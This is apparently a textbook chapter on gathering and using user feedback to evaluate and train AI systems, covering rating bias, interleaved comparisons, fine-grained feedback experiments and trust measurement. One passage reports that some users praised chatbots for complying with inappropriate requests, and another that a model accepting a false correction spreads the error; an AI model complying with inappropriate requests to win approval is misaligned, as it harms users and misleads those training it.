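### Random error and bias

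Averaging many ratings reduces random error, because the standard error of an average is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of single ratings and n is their number. The square root makes small differences expensive to detect. Suppose 80% of users approve of one version of a chatbot and 82% approve of the next. For a test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of ratings needed per version is

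n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 0.02²

or about 6,000. A fall from 80% to 70% would need only about 290 ratings per version, and a rise from 80% to 81% about 25,000. A product with millions of users can easily collect this many, but a hospital department with 40 users can't.

If the people who rate a system differ from those who don't, the average rating is biased, and collecting more ratings does not fix it. Suppose a million people use a chatbot and 80% of them are satisfied. Rating is optional, as it was for the eBay customers who could give stars to machine-translated product titles. If 2% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, there will be 16,000 thumbs up and 12,000 thumbs down, an approval rate of 57%. The standard error is only 0.3 percentage points, but the result is 23 points too low. With ten million users, the approval rate would still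 be 57%, with an even smaller standard error.

If the bias stayed the same, the developer could still use the ratings to compare versions. But an update can change who responds. Suppose the next version satisfies 82% of users, and a more visible feedback button raises the response rate of dissatisfied users from 6% to 8%. The approval rate then falls to 53%, although the chatbot has improved. Training a system to raise its ratings can introduce further bias.

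A developer who knew the response rates could correct the result by counting each thumbs-up 50 times (1/0.02) and each thumbs-down about 17 times (1/0.06), which gives 80% again. But the developer can't work out those rates from the ratings alone, because approval would also be 57% if 57% of users were satisfied and everyone was equally likely to respond. As with errors that users choose to report, the remedy is to take a random sample, here of users, and get nearly all of them to answer.

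### Comparing two versions directly

Personal rating habits distort a comparison less when the same people rate both versions. Suppose people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and a new version is better by half a point. If separate groups rate the two versions, the test needs about 390 people per version. If the same people rate both, a strict person is strict with both, and only the difference between each person's two ratings matters. If that difference has a standard deviation of 1 point, about 32 people are enough.

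People may also find comparisons easier than ratings. In *Beyond Feature Relevance*, Gajos reports that people tend to give inconsistent numerical ratings unless the scale is well grounded, and that asking which of two outcomes they prefer is much more robust.

In *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of people using a search engine and compared their clicks with human judgements of the results. Clicks were informative but biased, which made it hard to tell from them how good a result was in absolute terms. Clicks were reasonably accurate, on average, for inferring that a user preferred one result over another.

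In 2008, Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims tested whether clicks could show which of several search engines was best. They made the search ranking on arXiv.org, an online archive of scientific papers, worse in several ways so that they would know the correct order of the versions. They tried eight absolute measures, including the number of clicks, how often users reworded a query and how often they abandoned the results. With the amount of data they had, none of the measures reliably reflected the correct order.

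They then tried paired tests that interleave two rankings in a single list. In one version, the rankings take turns adding their highest-ranked paper that isn't already in the list, and a coin toss before each round decides which goes first. Suppose ranking A lists papers P, Q, R and ranking B lists Q, S, P. If A goes first, it adds P and B adds Q. If B goes first in the next round, it adds S and A adds R. The user sees P, Q, S, R, and a click on S counts for B. The ranking with more clicks wins that search. Both paired tests gave accurate and consistent results.

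Interleaving works better because it compares both rankings with the same user, on the same query, at the same moment. Someone who clicks on everything adds clicks to both rankings. An absolute measure can also be ambiguous, because few clicks may mean that the results were poor or that the first one answered the question. Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues (2012), in *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation*, extended the research to two major commercial search engines. They made the tests more sensitive by learning how much credit each click should get, instead of counting all clicks equally.

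Comparing two versions can't show whether either is good enough. In the Bradley-Terry model, which Kane and colleagues suggest for comparisons, only the ratio of the two scores matters, so two poor versions can produce exactly the same preferences as two excellent ones. A single comparison also carries at most one bit of information, and a comparison of two whole answers doesn't show which sentence made one of them worse.

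*The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) lists absolute scores as an advantage of ratings, because a developer can compare them with a fixed threshold. Ratings are also easier to collect in large numbers, while comparisons are less prone to inflation and better at separating the best options. The paper recommends collecting both.

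## Coarse and fine feedback compared in experiments

The online marketplace eBay has collected both star ratings and much finer feedback on its automatic translations. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) trained the same program on each kind of feedback, using product titles translated from English into Spanish.

### Star ratings and searches on eBay

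Customers who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the English original and could rate the translation from one to five stars. They left about 148,000 ratings on 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars.

Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the translations. Their average ratings didn't correlate with the customers' (ρ = −0.05, where 1 means that both groups ranked the titles identically). The experts also agreed poorly with one another (0.12, where 0 is chance), so the experiment doesn't show that they were right and the customers wrong. Product titles are often strings of keywords, and nobody seems able to rate their translations reliably with stars.

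Three other experts had the easier task of accepting or rejecting customers' ratings, and their agreement was much better, at 0.45. They accepted only 42.3% of the ratings, and tended to accept high ones and reject low ones. For instance, customers gave one star to a product title, for a packet of bean seeds, that the first experts had rated 4.66 on average. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that customers may have been influenced by the product, its photo or their general satisfaction with the purchase.

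The researchers then tried to improve a translation program that had never been trained on product titles. They measured its quality with BLEU, which scores translations from 0 to 100 by how much they overlap with human translations.

| Training on eBay data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.2 |
| Random ratings as rewards | 28.2 |
| Copying only the translations with five stars | 34.4 |
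| Copying a random selection of the same size | 34.2 |
| Copying all the rated translations | 34.5 |

Real ratings were no more useful than random ones. Training the program to copy eBay's existing translations helped a lot because it learned how to translate product titles, but using only the five-star translations made no significant difference.

The finer feedback came from searches. When a customer typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English, found matching products and displayed their titles in Spanish. The researchers recorded which title the customer clicked on. If someone searches for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicks on a title that uses "cerradura" for the lock, the program can learn that this customer would use "candado". The researchers rewarded the program for each word of a translation that also appeared in the query.

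With this training, BLEU rose by six points to 34.5. Copying the translations in the search data without any word rewards already gave 34.4, so the rewards added very little, although the difference was statistically significant. The rewards had a clearer effect on how well the titles matched customers' queries, a score that was 46% before training, 63% after copying alone and 68% with the word rewards.

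The searches differed from the star ratings in more than their level of detail. There were over twice as many searches, and customers had reason to word them carefully because they wanted to find something. A query can also be used to score any new translation of the title, whereas a star rating applies only to the translation the customer saw.

### Marking the correct parts of a translation

A simulation by another eBay team separates the effect of detail more cleanly. Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, studied what would happen if users highlighted the correct part of a translation. Their program learns by maximising

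Σ wᵢ log p(eᵢ | e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁, f)

where f is the original sentence, eᵢ is the i-th word of the program's own translation, and wᵢ is 1 if the user marked that word as correct and 0 otherwise. The program therefore learns to repeat the marked words and ignores the rest. Feedback on whole sentences is the special case in which every word in a sentence has the same weight.

| Feedback | English to Spanish (BLEU) | German to English (BLEU) |
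|---|---|---|
| None, copying its own translations | 35.6 | 31.4 |
| One score per sentence | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Correct part marked | 38.8 | 32.3 |

In one case, the program had to translate "Die Krise ist vorüber" ("The crisis is over"). Without feedback, it wrote "The crisis is above all". The training data contained nine sentences in which "vorüber" meant "over", and the original program had translated the word correctly in three of them. Marking "is over" as correct in those three let the program learn the phrase even if the rest of the translation was wrong.

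The researchers simulated user feedback by comparing each translation with a human one and marking the longest run of words they had in common, so the marks were nearly perfect. They then added errors to the Spanish marks. Leaving a quarter of the correct words unmarked made almost no difference, and leaving half unmarked lowered BLEU only from 38.8 to 38.1. Wrong marks did more harm. When a quarter of the marked words were incorrect, the score fell to 37.2, and when half were, it fell to 35.6, the same as with no feedback.

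### Several kinds of feedback on the same chatbot

Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, collected both coarse and fine feedback from the same people on the same answers. Paid workers chatted with bots that wrote a search query, picked out useful search results and then composed a reply. After each reply, the workers said whether it was satisfactory and, if not, described the problem in their own words. They also chose which of these steps had gone wrong and corrected it by writing a better query, selecting the relevant search result or writing a better reply.

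The researchers used this feedback to train two bots with about three billion parameters each. In new conversations, the trained bots gave the following shares of good replies.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Good or bad, to choose between finished replies | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Good or bad, to guide each word | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Comments in the user's own words | 37.0% | 51.3% |
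| Better replies written by users | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to individual stages | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to stages, plus good or bad | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Corrections to individual stages were the most useful single kind of feedback for both bots. They were especially easy to use with SeeKeR, which already had a separate step for extracting knowledge from search results. A correction also gives the bot a right answer to copy, so the advantage may come from that answer as well as from knowing where the error was.

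The other rankings depended on the bot and the training method. For SeeKeR, good-or-bad ratings were more useful than complete replies written by users, while the reverse was true for BlenderBot 2. The ratings worked best with a method called Director, which adds a second output to the model. This output estimates how likely each possible next word is to belong to a good reply, and the program combines the estimate with the word's usual probability. The free-text comments may have done less well because the researchers used them indirectly, by training the bots to reproduce them.

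Adding coarse ratings to detailed corrections raised BlenderBot 2's share of good replies by five percentage points. One possible reason is that a model can learn what to imitate from corrections and what to avoid from bad ratings.

Xu and colleagues caution that their workers were paid to fill in the forms. Ordinary users might stop using a chatbot that asked them to correct its search queries, so simple ratings or natural comments could produce more useful data overall.

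### Marking faults in long answers

A single score for a longer text has to cover many separate faults. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* that more precise feedback could help. They first trained the language model GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an existing program that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1.

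In one version, the model received a single reward for the whole text. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity before that sentence minus its toxicity after it. For example, if the toxicity is 0 at the start, 0.1 after one sentence, 0.1 after two and 0.7 after three, the rewards are −0.1, 0 and −0.6. These add up to −0.7, the same penalty that the whole text would get. The two versions therefore differ only in where they place the penalty, which is a simple case of the credit assignment problem.

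Before training, the most toxic of four outputs had an average toxicity of 0.192. Training with one reward for the whole text reduced this to 0.130, and training with a reward for each sentence reduced it to 0.081. The model trained with sentence rewards also learned faster and wrote more fluently. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, so sentence rewards were useful even though they added only a little detail.

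In the main experiment, people judged answers to factual questions that a small language model had written from given passages. They marked irrelevant or repetitive parts, false or unsupported statements, and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of these three kinds of fault. The first scored parts of sentences, the second scored whole sentences, and the third scored the complete answer. The first two gave +1 for no error and −1 for an error, with weights of 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. A short sentence that was relevant but false would earn 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, while a relevant and true one would earn 0.8.

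The same people also ranked answers by overall quality. Marking the faults in one answer took about six minutes, as did comparing four answers with one another. The model trained on marked faults made fewer errors of every kind than the model trained on rankings. People preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, with the rest tied. The difference is modest, but the test gave an advantage to the model trained on rankings, because it had been trained on the same kind of judgement.

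One reason may be that overall quality is hard to predict. The reward model trained on comparisons matched people's choices only 57.2% of the time, while the reward model for missing information scored the more complete answer higher 70.9% of the time.

Separate rewards also let developers adjust the balance between goals. Giving relevance more weight made the answers shorter but less accurate and less complete. Removing the relevance reward led the model to copy large parts of the passages, and its answers became nearly twice as long.

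CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, found a way to use such marks without training a reward model:

1. A person highlights the parts of an answer they like or dislike and ticks reasons for each choice.
2. The language model that wrote the answer revises it from left to right, fixing one disliked part at a time.
3. Each version and the one after it form a training pair, and the language model learns to prefer the later version.

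People disliked an average of 4.7 parts per answer, so each annotated answer gave several training pairs. Marking and comparing two answers took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for comparing them without marking. Most of the effort probably went into reading the answers and deciding which was better.

The researchers trained versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 277 annotated answers and had people compare the results. They converted the preferences into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

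| Training pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Preferred answer and rejected answer | 1465 |
| Original and version with one fault fixed | 1525 |
| Original and fully revised version | 1612 |
| Every version and the next one | 1634 |

By the usual Elo formula, the best model would beat the one trained on ordinary comparisons about 73% of the time. But the ratings come from only 263 human judgements on 40 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their ratings runs from 4 to 247 points. Training on every intermediate version was not significantly better than training on only the original and final versions.

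Annotators hardly ever marked exactly the same parts for the same reasons. They agreed much more on which answer was better (0.47, where 0 is chance). CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the differences in marking aren't real disagreement, because nobody had to mark every fault, and people might well have accepted one another's marks. The translation simulation supports this to some extent, since missing marks did little harm there. But CH-Wang and colleagues didn't ask annotators to check one another's marks, so some could have been mistakes. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, people also disagreed about exactly where faults began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained them, so the researchers trained their reward models on sentences and parts of sentences instead of the exact words marked.

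### More levels of preference

Feedback can also be more informative without referring to a smaller part of the output. A person comparing two answers could say that one is slightly better, or that they are equally good, instead of just choosing one. Developers often throw this information away. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the developers of Llama 3 recorded four degrees of preference, but merged the two strongest and discarded the others.

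To use all the degrees, Liu, Pan and colleagues give each a number Z between 0 and 1 and train the reward model to minimise

−Z log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − Z) log σ(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers, and σ turns the difference into a probability. If Z is 1, training pushes the first score up and the second down. If Z is 0.5, it pulls the two scores together.

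Extra levels help because they make labels less random. Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first answer. With two levels, a randomly chosen person gives a label of 1 with probability 0.8 and a label of 0 otherwise, so the labels have a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16. With a middle level, the label could be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 otherwise, which keeps the mean at 0.8 but lowers the variance to 0.06. The researchers prove that, as long as the mean stays correct, finer labels never increase a standard measure of how easily a model fits noise in its training data.

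In one experiment, a small Llama reward model trained on two-level labels chose the better answer in 76.7% of cases on test data unlike its training data. Accuracy rose to 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. A Gemma model improved from 82.4% to 85.8% with three levels and gained almost nothing more from five. On data similar to the training set, the number of levels made little difference for either model.

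These labels came from a larger reward model, which the researchers programmed to keep the mean correct. Real people might choose the middle option because they are tired or haven't read the answers properly, and the mean would then be wrong. The researchers suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. This gives the phrase a definite value, but annotators must then predict other people's opinions.

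### When more detailed scores made a model worse

Asking about more aspects of an output does not always help. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models for computer-generated images, using about 5,000 images. Nine people rated each image on a four-point scale for how well it suited a written prompt and a purpose, such as a phone background or a T-shirt.

The coarse reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. The fine-grained models first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether an image was distorted, photorealistic or funny, and whether it contained the objects in the prompt. They then calculated the overall rating as a weighted sum of these attributes. The coarse model predicted people's ratings better, even though the fine-grained models had learned from the attribute scores in addition to the same ratings.

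To find out why, the researchers replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule that judged an image good or bad by checking whether it was photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic. A model trained on these three attributes now did better than the coarse one. Adding the other image attributes made little difference, but a model trained only on attributes not in the rule did far worse.

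The results reversed because the artificial rule depended entirely on attributes that the researchers knew and had measured, whereas in the first experiment they had to guess which attributes mattered to people. A two-step model can use only the information its attributes capture. If people like an image for its colours and no attribute describes colour, the two-step model misses this, but a coarse model can still learn it from the overall ratings. Collins and colleagues also note that a weighted sum may be too simple to describe people's preferences.

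The quality of the attribute scores may also have affected the results. The scores came from AI models and may have differed from those people would have given. This could not have mattered in the second experiment, because the rule used the same AI scores.

The coarse model's advantage also disappeared in a more practical test. The researchers had each reward model pick the best images from a new set and asked people which picks they preferred. People chose the coarse model's image in 25.6% of cases and the fine-grained model's in 24.9%, and were unsure in the rest.

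Detailed questions about images also took a lot of time to answer. People needed 53 seconds on average to say which of two images was better overall. Answering separate questions about eight aspects of image quality would have taken 186 seconds in total, and for most of them people were unsure more than half the time. Marking faults in text took hardly any extra time because people had to read everything anyway, whereas an image can be judged at a glance.

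Detailed feedback can also be unhelpful when it separately rates steps that only make sense together. *UserRL* (2025) trained assistants in eight simulated environments and found that scoring the whole interaction worked better than rewarding each turn on its own. For example, a clarifying question may achieve nothing at the time but lead to a better answer later.

### Comments in ordinary conversations

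People who use chatbots often give detailed feedback without being asked, such as "that's too long" or "you forgot the second part". Developers can collect these comments from chat records instead of asking users to mark faults or fill in a form. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, and found that in about 27% of messages, users tried to get a better answer by adding feedback or clarification. Only about 1% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction.

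Researchers disagree about how useful these comments are for training. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied WildChat and LMSYS, a collection in which people mostly tested and compared chatbots. Praise was an unreliable sign of a good answer. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised a chatbot for complying with an inappropriate request. Training a model to repeat every praised answer would reinforce such compliance.

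The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to the original requests, either with the user's complaint or without it, and trained two smaller models on these answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, including the complaints helped in three of four comparisons and made almost no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, including them lowered the score every time. One model trained on WildChat data scored 51.7 on WildBench without the complaints and 31.8 with them.

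Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan. A model trained to answer the original request with the revised, vegan recipe learns to assume that people want vegan pasta. The user's comment was accurate and specific, but it described what one person wanted, not a fault in the first answer.

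Identifying complaints is also error-prone. The researchers used a language model to sort users' messages into praise, complaints and everything else, but it was right only 55% of the time when it had to label every message in a conversation.

#### Were the automated judges at fault?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the comments are useful but automated judges fail to notice the improvement. They took answers to 500 difficult questions and had a language model insert a known error into each. In one example, a database command meant to delete only inactive users lost its condition, so it would delete all users. Another model then tried to improve each answer, with or without a simulated user comment.

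The comments had three levels of detail. The coarsest only marked the answer as wrong, the next described the problem, and the most detailed explained how to fix it. Without a comment, a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) repaired 86.3% of the answers, and a small one (Qwen3-8B) repaired 49.2%. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of comment added to these rates and, in brackets, the share of the remaining failures this represents.

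| Comment | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | +3.4 (25%) | +10.3 (20%) |
| What the problem is | +6.3 (46%) | +16.7 (33%) |
| How to fix it | +9.3 (68%) | +31.6 (62%) |

Each additional level of detail helped both models. The small model gained more percentage points, mainly because it had more errors to repair. As a share of each model's errors, the gains were similar, and slightly larger for the large model. Even telling a model only that its answer was wrong was useful, because this led it to look for a real error instead of polishing the style.

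This is the most direct comparison of the three levels, but it has important limits. The comments came from a language model that had exact information about the error, which real users often lack. The models also used the comments only to revise the current answer. The researchers expect the same pattern in training but did not test it.

The test of real comments used 1,000 cases from public conversations and left out those that reflected only personal taste. Comments raised the share of answers that addressed the user's complaint from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. A language model labeled whether each answer addressed the complaint, but agreement between its labels and human labels was only 0.24 on the scale where 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.81 for the inserted errors, so those results are much more reliable.

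The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the revisions made with and without comments. In the cases they examined, only the revision made with a comment had fixed the inserted error, so Gemini should always have chosen it. It did so only 54.6% of the time for the large model's revisions. Gemini seemed to favour stylistic improvements, and it did worse on errors that models struggled to find by themselves.

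This weakens part of the case against user comments. In their own direct comparison of answers, Liu, Zhang and Choi used an automated scorer, which rated the answers written without the complaint higher even when its input included the complaint. Their training results also depended on an automated judge. But nobody has repeated that training with a better judge, so some of the harm on complex requests may well be real.

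#### Training on what users say next

Jin and colleagues got better results by discarding most of the noise before training. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model finds messages in which users try to get a better answer by giving feedback.
2. The model being trained rewrites its earlier answer in response to the feedback.
3. A reward model checks that the new answer is better than the old one, and a further filter removes low-quality examples.
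4. The model learns to prefer the new answer to the old one, given the conversation and a summary of the user's preferences from earlier chats.

The summary reduces the problem with the vegan recipe, because a model can learn to suggest vegan dishes only to people who have shown they want them. The filtering increased the method's gains from 2.5 to 23.4 points on tests based on real users, and from 3.3 to 17.7 points on standard tests.

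Much of this improvement appeared even when the model learned from answers written without the user's comments. An automated judge preferred the untrained model's answers to ChatGPT's in 32.5% of cases. This rose to 46.3% after training on new answers written without the comments, and to 52.0% after training on answers written with them. The comments therefore account for about six of the 20 percentage points. Ten human judges preferred the model trained with comments to the original in 72.6% of cases, but they did not compare it with the model trained without them.

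The researchers also tried comments that gave only the location of an error. Simulated users read 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems and made remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". After the model trained on its own corrected solutions, its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The researchers did not compare it with a model that had tried the problems again without comments, so it is hard to tell how much the location mattered. The simulated users also relied on human labels for each step, so they were better at finding errors than most real users would be.

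Another method turns a comment directly into feedback on individual words. Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the same language model twice. It first answers a request x. After the user replies with a message o, the program calculates how probable each word of the answer would have been if the model had seen that message in advance. Training then moves the model's original probabilities towards these new ones. The feedback on the whole answer y is

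log π(y | x, o) − log π(y | x)

where π is the probability that the model gives the answer. As with the policy gradient, each logarithm is a sum over the tokens, so the difference can be calculated for each token separately.

Suppose a chatbot writes that a treaty dates from 1991, and the user replies, "No, that's the wrong year". The model might have given "1991" a probability of 0.6 before the reply and 0.06 after taking it into account. The difference in logarithms, about −2.3, is the score for "1991", and training on it makes the model much less likely to give that year in future. The word "treaty" might have a probability of 0.8 both times, so its score is zero and training doesn't change it. The model's own probabilities therefore turn one short remark into feedback on each word.

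The same step can also spread a mistake. If the treaty really was signed in 1991 and the model accepts the user's correction, it will learn to give everyone the wrong date.

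## Trust ratings: what they measure and whether they follow the system's accuracy

A trust rating can't guide a correction the way a comment on a particular answer can, but it might still reveal a drop in the system's performance. This requires trust to fall when the system gets worse and stay level otherwise.

### Trust as an attitude

*Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* lists 11 definitions of trust that researchers have used. The most common, from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent (a machine or another person) will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable if the agent fails.

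Reliance is behavior, such as leaving an autopilot switched on. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an autopilot but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

Lee and See also describe how closely trust can match a system's capability. Trust is well calibrated if its level fits what the system can do. It has high resolution if large differences in capability produce large differences in trust. It has high functional specificity if people trust each function according to how well that function works, and high temporal specificity if trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability.

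How well trust ratings warn of a drop in accuracy depends mainly on their resolution (how much trust changes when accuracy changes) and temporal specificity (how soon it changes). Someone who always trusts a program slightly too much can still give a useful warning if their trust falls when the program gets worse. But the trust of a user who judges a program by its whole history may hardly change. If 900 of its first 1,000 answers were right and only 70 of the next 100 are, its overall accuracy drops only from 90% to about 88%.

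Besides performance, Lee and See list two other bases for trust: process, which is how the system works, and purpose, which is why its designers built it. A clearer display or a reassuring statement from the manufacturer could therefore raise trust without making any output more accurate, as flattery can. In several studies that Lee and See review, trust changed substantially with the automation's capability for some people and relatively little for others.

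### Two common questionnaires

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they agree with a set of statements. Madsen and Gregor's 2000 questionnaire has 25 statements in five groups.

| Part of the questionnaire | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Perceived reliability | "I can rely on the system to function properly." |
| Perceived technical competence | "The system uses appropriate methods to reach decisions." |
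| Perceived understandability | "It is easy to follow what the system does." |
| Faith | "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself." |
| Personal attachment | "I like using the system for decision making." |

Many of these statements have little to do with accuracy. For their face-detector experiment, Honeycutt and colleagues took one statement from each of the first three groups, including the one about how easy the system is to follow. If better detection raised agreement with "The system performs reliably" by one point and left the other two answers unchanged, the average of the three would rise by only a third of a point.

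The questionnaire that researchers use most often to measure trust in AI has 12 statements. Seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable", and five are negative, such as "I am wary of the system". Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed it from people's judgments about words instead of from a theory of trust, as they describe in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). Seven graduate students in linguistics or English helped them narrow a list of words to 96. Another 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust, and further participants judged how similar the words were. The researchers sorted the words into 12 clusters and based one statement on each.

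*Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of human-robot interaction questionnaires, criticises the questionnaire's developers for never reporting how they turned the words into statements, and says they may never have tested the statements. Later studies have tested them. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, judged the questionnaire valid and reliable for AI. However, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that it skews answers towards the positive end. This bias matters less when comparing versions of a system.

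The largest of these tests is in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025). Each of 1,485 people watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked properly and the other failed. On a scale of 1 to 7, average trust was 4.57 for the working chatbot and 2.00 for the failing one, and 4.10 for the working car and 2.06 for the failing one. Whether the system worked accounted for about 45% of the variation in trust scores (η² = 0.45). By a common rule of thumb, an η² of 0.14 or more is a large effect.

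These failures were blatant, though. The failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian. The questionnaire can clearly distinguish a working system from a broken one, but a developer usually needs to know whether an update has changed accuracy by a few percentage points.

Scharowski and colleagues also found that a model with separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a model with one combined score. Jian and colleagues had treated the two as opposites because participants' ratings of words were almost perfectly negatively correlated (about −0.95), but those participants were judging the meanings of words rather than AI systems. A combined score cannot distinguish a user who is neither confident in a new program nor suspicious of it from one who is both.

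### Stated trust and reliance

Developers can often measure reliance without a questionnaire, by recording whether people accept, check or ignore a system's outputs. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) used two such measures. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. The agreement fraction is the share of final predictions that match the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopted the model's prediction.

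Suppose someone makes 20 predictions, agrees with the model on 12 from the start and switches to its answer on two of the other eight. The agreement fraction is 14/20, or 70%, but the switch fraction is 2/8, or 25%. In 12 of the 14 agreements, the person would have given the same answer without the model, so the agreement fraction overstates how much they relied on it.

Stated trust and reliance do not always agree. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, found a mismatch between the trust people reported and the trust they showed in their behaviour. Lee and See describe a study that measured people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on complacency surprisingly detected more of its failures (53.4%) than people who scored low (18.7%).

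Reliance is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. People may accept a wrong output because they are busy, or reject a right one because they prefer their own judgement. Yin and colleagues cite experiments in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it made better predictions than people did. In other research, people relied on an algorithm more when they could adjust its predictions slightly. Neither change required a change in the algorithm's accuracy.

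### Trust after people learn how accurate a model is

Yin and colleagues found that information about a model's accuracy affected both people's stated trust in the model and their reliance on it. Participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their dates again. In the first experiment, 1,994 people each made 40 predictions with a model's help. The researchers told some of them that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and gave the rest no figure. The model's predictions were the same for everyone.

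After 20 predictions, a screen showed participants how accurate they and the model had been so far. The model's score was always 80%. At the end, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they had trusted the model during each half. The table shows how strongly the accuracy figure they were given at the start affected each measure (η²).

| Measure | Before the screen | After the screen |
|---|---|---|
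| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Trust rating | 0.049 | 0.008 |

All six effects were statistically significant, and trust ratings followed much the same pattern as reliance. But this agreement is between averages for large groups, so it doesn't show that a particular person's rating predicts what that person will do. The experiment also shows that a number in the instructions can raise trust without any change in the outputs.

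Another experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the model accuracy that participants saw on the screen. The model was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of its first 20 predictions, then made the same predictions for everyone in the second half. In that half, people's trust ratings and their reliance on the model depended significantly on the accuracy they had seen, regardless of whether the researchers had initially described the model as 50% or 90% accurate.

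This is good evidence that trust responds to accuracy, but participants didn't have to work out the accuracy. They never learned whether any single prediction was right, so their main source of information was the accuracy figure on the screen. A developer who already has such a figure learns nothing new about accuracy from users' trust ratings.

Yin and colleagues also describe earlier research that is closer to ordinary use. People looked for faulty items on a simulated production line with the help of an automated system, and judged its accuracy from feedback on the results. Their trust settled at a level that correlated with the system's accuracy, although failures affected trust more than successes did. A developer would therefore need to know whether users find out about the system's errors. People using a spam filter soon notice unwanted messages in their inbox, but someone who asks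 a chatbot about history may never discover an error.

Yin and colleagues' data fitted the idea that trust changed because people compared the model with themselves. People tended to trust the model more after the screen if it had done better than they had, except when its score was far below the accuracy they had been led to expect. If a model is right 80% of the time, a beginner who is right 65% of the time may come to trust it more, while an expert who is right 90% of the time may come to trust it less. Staff could therefore lose trust in an unchanged program as they become more skilled.

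### Robots that estimate trust from moment to moment

Trust can be more useful when a system estimates it continually and connects it to recent events. In *OPTIMo* (2015), Xu and Dudek modelled the trust of a person who supervises a robot and can take over from it. Their program treats trust as a hidden quantity that changes over time, and estimates it from the interaction history, including how well the robot has performed and when the operator has stepped in. Each operator gets a separate model, because people differ in how readily they intervene.

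The basic calculation is easiest to see with only two levels of trust. Suppose the program gives a probability of 0.8 that an operator's trust is high. In any minute, this operator takes over with probability 0.1 if trust is high and 0.5 if it is low. If the operator takes over, the probability that trust is high becomes

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.44

If a minute then passes without a takeover, it rises again to 0.59. The program can make these updates without interrupting the operator with a questionnaire.

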